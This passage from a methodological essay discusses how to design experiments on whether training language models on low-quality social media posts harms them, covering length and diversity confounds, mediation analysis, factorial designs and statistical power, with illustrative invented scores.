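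Models trained on the original text and models trained on the simplified text did about equally well after fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Without fine-tuning, the 500-million-parameter model scored 41.0% on the easier ARC questions when trained on the original text and 34.0% when trained on the simplified text.

The cause of that gap is unclear because simplification also changed other properties of the text. It reduced the corpus from 2.00 billion tokens to 1.71 billion and the number of distinct words from 5.23 million to 2.76 million. The type-token ratio fell from 0.33% to 0.19%, though a shorter corpus would normally have a higher ratio. About a fifth of the rewritten paragraphs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or less with the original, so some facts may have been lost. Velasco and Roque describe the simplification as a change in complexity but also draw conclusions about lexical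 diversity from it.

In a better version, the researcher would use the same model to rewrite every post twice, once to improve the reasoning and once to weaken it. Both corpora would then share the model's style, whereas rewrites and original posts would differ in style. The two versions of each post should have the same length and main claim, and if they don't, the researcher should drop both. Nguyen and colleagues filtered their web pages again after rewriting them, so their final corpora covered different pages. The main weakness of the paired design is that deliberately weakened posts may not resemble the junk that people post.

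### Length and the overlap problem

The simplest way to control for length is to use junk and good posts with the same distribution of lengths. Joining posts into blocks of equal size also keeps the number of weight updates equal, and the training software can stop the model from using one post to predict the next. Velasco and Roque instead trained on separate paragraphs, with the same number in each corpus, so both models got the same number of updates even though the corpora differed in tokens.

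Researchers could test length more directly by splitting each long control post into pieces of under 30 tokens and shuffling them, which would keep almost the same words, subjects and authors. If the scores didn't fall, short length alone could not explain the damage. A fall would be harder to interpret because cutting up an argument also makes it less coherent.

Matching requires junk and good posts that are alike in every other respect, and there may be few or none, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap. In the engagement version of the tweet experiment, the junk and good posts did not overlap in length. In the medical image study, realism and variety had a correlation of −0.92, so images that were high or low on both must have been rare.

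Matching the good posts to the junk by subject can replace the difference in subject with a difference in repetition. Suppose celebrity gossip makes up 40% of the junk but only 1% of the good posts. A pool of 1.2 million good tokens would contain 12,000 tokens of gossip, but a matched corpus of the same size needs 480,000. The researcher would have to include each good post about gossip 40 times.

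*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) studies a related problem, the effect of one feature of a text on its readers. It separates that feature from the rest of the text and identifies two sources of error. The description of the rest may omit something important, or texts with and without the feature may overlap too little in other respects. In a study of junk posts, reducing the first error increases the second, because a more detailed description of each post makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer posts that match.

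The solution is usually to ask a narrower question, using only the lengths and subjects in which both kinds of post are common, and to report how much of the junk this leaves out. Researchers can also rewrite posts to supply the missing combinations, if the rewritten posts are realistic enough.

### What mediation analysis would have to assume

Mediation analysis is meant to divide the effect of junk into a part that passes through low diversity and a part that doesn't. The usual method fits two regressions, one that predicts diversity from the junk label and one that predicts the test score from both the label and diversity.

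Mediation analysis, which would estimate how much of junk's effect passes through diversity, depends on strong assumptions. Nothing unmeasured can affect any two of the junk label, diversity and the test score. Junk also must not change another property that affects both diversity and the test score. Length probably violates this last condition, since junk posts are shorter, and short posts change most diversity scores and can damage a model in their own right. Assigning corpora to models at random doesn't solve this, because it doesn't vary diversity separately from everything else in the corpus.

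Each corpus also counts as only one observation, so a regression would need dozens of corpora with a training run on each.

A simpler check is whether diversity changed in the direction that could explain the result. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) compared methods of selecting synthetic text in African languages. The method whose text trained the best classifier also had the lowest diversity score, 0.590, so greater diversity, at least of the kind the score measures, couldn't explain its success. If researchers can set diversity directly, a factorial design avoids most of these assumptions.

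### A full design for tweets

Such an experiment could use posts of 40 to 80 tokens, with 20,000 posts in each corpus and an average of 60 tokens. Every corpus would then have 1.2 million tokens, about the size of those in the tweet study, and the same distribution of lengths. Seven corpora and an untrained comparison would cover the main explanations:

| Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Good posts on many subjects | Reference for the other three combinations |
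| Good posts on a few subjects, with similar phrasing | Effect of low diversity without bad text |
| Junk posts on many subjects | Effect of bad text without low diversity |
| Junk posts on a few subjects, with similar phrasing | Both together |
| 2,000 good posts, ten copies each | Separates copying from a narrow range of subjects |
| Random tweets of the same lengths | Effect of ordinary text from the platform |
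| C4 web pages, cut to the same lengths | Effect of continual pretraining on neutral text |
| None, instruction tuning only | Starting point |

Raters should judge accuracy and reasoning, not length, repetition or subject. They also need to be reliable. In the tweet study, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 76% of the time. If the people were right and the errors were equally common in both directions, 24% of the "good" corpus was junk, compared with 76% of the "junk" corpus. That is a difference of 52 percentage points, about half of what the labels suggest. Such errors understate the importance of quality, and so could make diversity look more important by comparison. Keeping only the posts on which several raters agree would reduce these errors.

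After removing links and usernames, the researchers should compare the good and junk corpora on compression ratio, share of near-copies, Vendi scores for embeddings and gradients, and number of posts per author. A reasonable rule is that, on these measures, good and junk corpora at the same level of diversity should differ by less than a tenth of the gap between the varied and narrow ones. The narrow corpora should cover the same few subjects, and the varied and narrow versions of each corpus should have the same average quality. The starting model's loss on each corpus would roughly measure how far that corpus is from the model's earlier training data.

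Researchers should choose the outcomes before training. The main table in the tweet study has 20 scores for each model, and if those were independent, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A better plan would be to name one main outcome, such as ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, and two others, such as RULER and AdvBench.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 1.2 million tokens takes about $6\times 8\times10^{9}\times 3.6\times10^{6}\approx 1.7\times10^{17}$ operations, or about seven minutes on one modern GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. Even at a tenth of that speed, a run would take little more than an hour of GPU time, excluding testing. With four models and five samples of each of the seven corpora, the experiment would need 140 such runs.

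### Reading the results

These scores are invented. They show what the four main corpora might produce on ARC-Challenge:

| | Varied | Narrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| **Junk** | 68 | 56 | 62 |
| **Average** | 71 | 63 | |

The main effect of quality is $72-62=10$ points, and the main effect of diversity is $71-63=8$ points. The interaction is

$$(74-68)-(70-56)=6-14=-8.$$

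Junk lowers scores by 6 points when the text is varied and by 14 when it is narrow. *Mind the instructions* (2023), which used a factorial design to study prompts, notes that main effects can be interpreted directly when factors don't interact. The factors in this table do interact, so the average drop of 10 points is too high for varied text and too low for narrow text.

A study that compared only good varied text with narrow junk would find a gap of 18 points but couldn't determine how much of it comes from diversity. If we narrow the good text first, performance drops 4 points, and switching to junk lowers it another 14. If we switch to junk first, performance drops 6 points, and narrowing the text lowers it another 12. Diversity therefore accounts for either 22% or 67% of the gap, depending on the order. Mediation analysis has the same problem, so a single percentage would be misleading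 whenever the interaction is large.

Other results would support other accounts. These scores are also invented, for a model that scores 76 before training on any of the corpora:

| Account | Good, varied | Good, narrow | Junk, varied | Junk, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 74 | 74 | 60 | 60 |
| Diversity alone | 74 | 60 | 74 | 60 |
| Junk harmful only when narrow | 74 | 74 | 74 | 60 |
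| Length, or distance from earlier training data | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

The last row assumes that the four corpora are equally short and equally far from the earlier data. The controls could help separate the effect of length from the effect of that distance. If short pieces of C4 did as much damage as the tweets but full-length C4 pages did not, length would be the likelier cause.

An interaction can also come from the scale of the test. A model that already scores close to chance can't score much lower, so a second source of harm will seem to add nothing. The test should therefore leave room for scores to fall.

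### How many runs, and on how many models

Random variation between training runs makes an interaction harder to detect than a main effect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs on the same kind of corpus, and $n$ the number of runs for each of the four. A main effect compares the average of two corpora with the average of the other two, while the interaction adds and subtracts all four at full weight. Their standard errors are

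$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

The interaction therefore needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

The tweet study gives a rough idea of $\sigma$. Two of its tables report RULER scores for what seem to be the same five mixtures of engagement-based junk and control text, but the scores differ between the tables by 0.8 to 5.2 points. Xing and colleagues don't explain the differences, which may come from a change in the control data as well as chance. If chance alone caused them, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

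With $\sigma=2$ and five runs per corpus, the standard error is 0.9 points for a main effect and 1.8 for the interaction. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% threshold, which means 2.5 points for a main effect and 5 for the interaction. Detecting an interaction of 3 points with the same probability would take about 14 runs per corpus.

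The runs should also use different samples of posts. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) collected each dataset five times and fine-tuned a model five times on each version. That made 25 runs, but they were not 25 independent tests of the data. If the choice of posts and the random seed each add a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of those runs has a standard error of

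$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5}+\frac{2^2}{25}}\approx 0.98.$$

Twenty-five samples with one run each would reduce it to 0.57. Repeated runs on one sample still show how much of the variation comes from training. A bootstrap over test questions misses the variation from both training and the choice of sample.

The effect size also depends on whether a study compares the loss with the variation between repeated runs of one model or with the variation between models. Suppose four models score 40, 70, 80 and 90 after control text, and junk lowers each score by exactly 5 points. The standard deviation between models is about 22 points, so Hedges' *g* is only 0.2 after its correction for small samples. If repeated runs of each model had a standard deviation of 1 point, the same loss would be five standard deviations, a very large effect.

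Comparing junk-trained and control versions of the same model removes the differences in ability between models. In the tweet study, engagement-based junk lowered the four models' ARC-Challenge scores with chain of thought by 14.9, 4.5, 6.7 and 3.9 points relative to control. The average loss is 7.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 15.6. All four models got worse, but four are too few to estimate the average loss for models in general, especially as three are Qwen models. More runs per model would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the spread comes from Llama's much larger loss. Adding other model families would help more.
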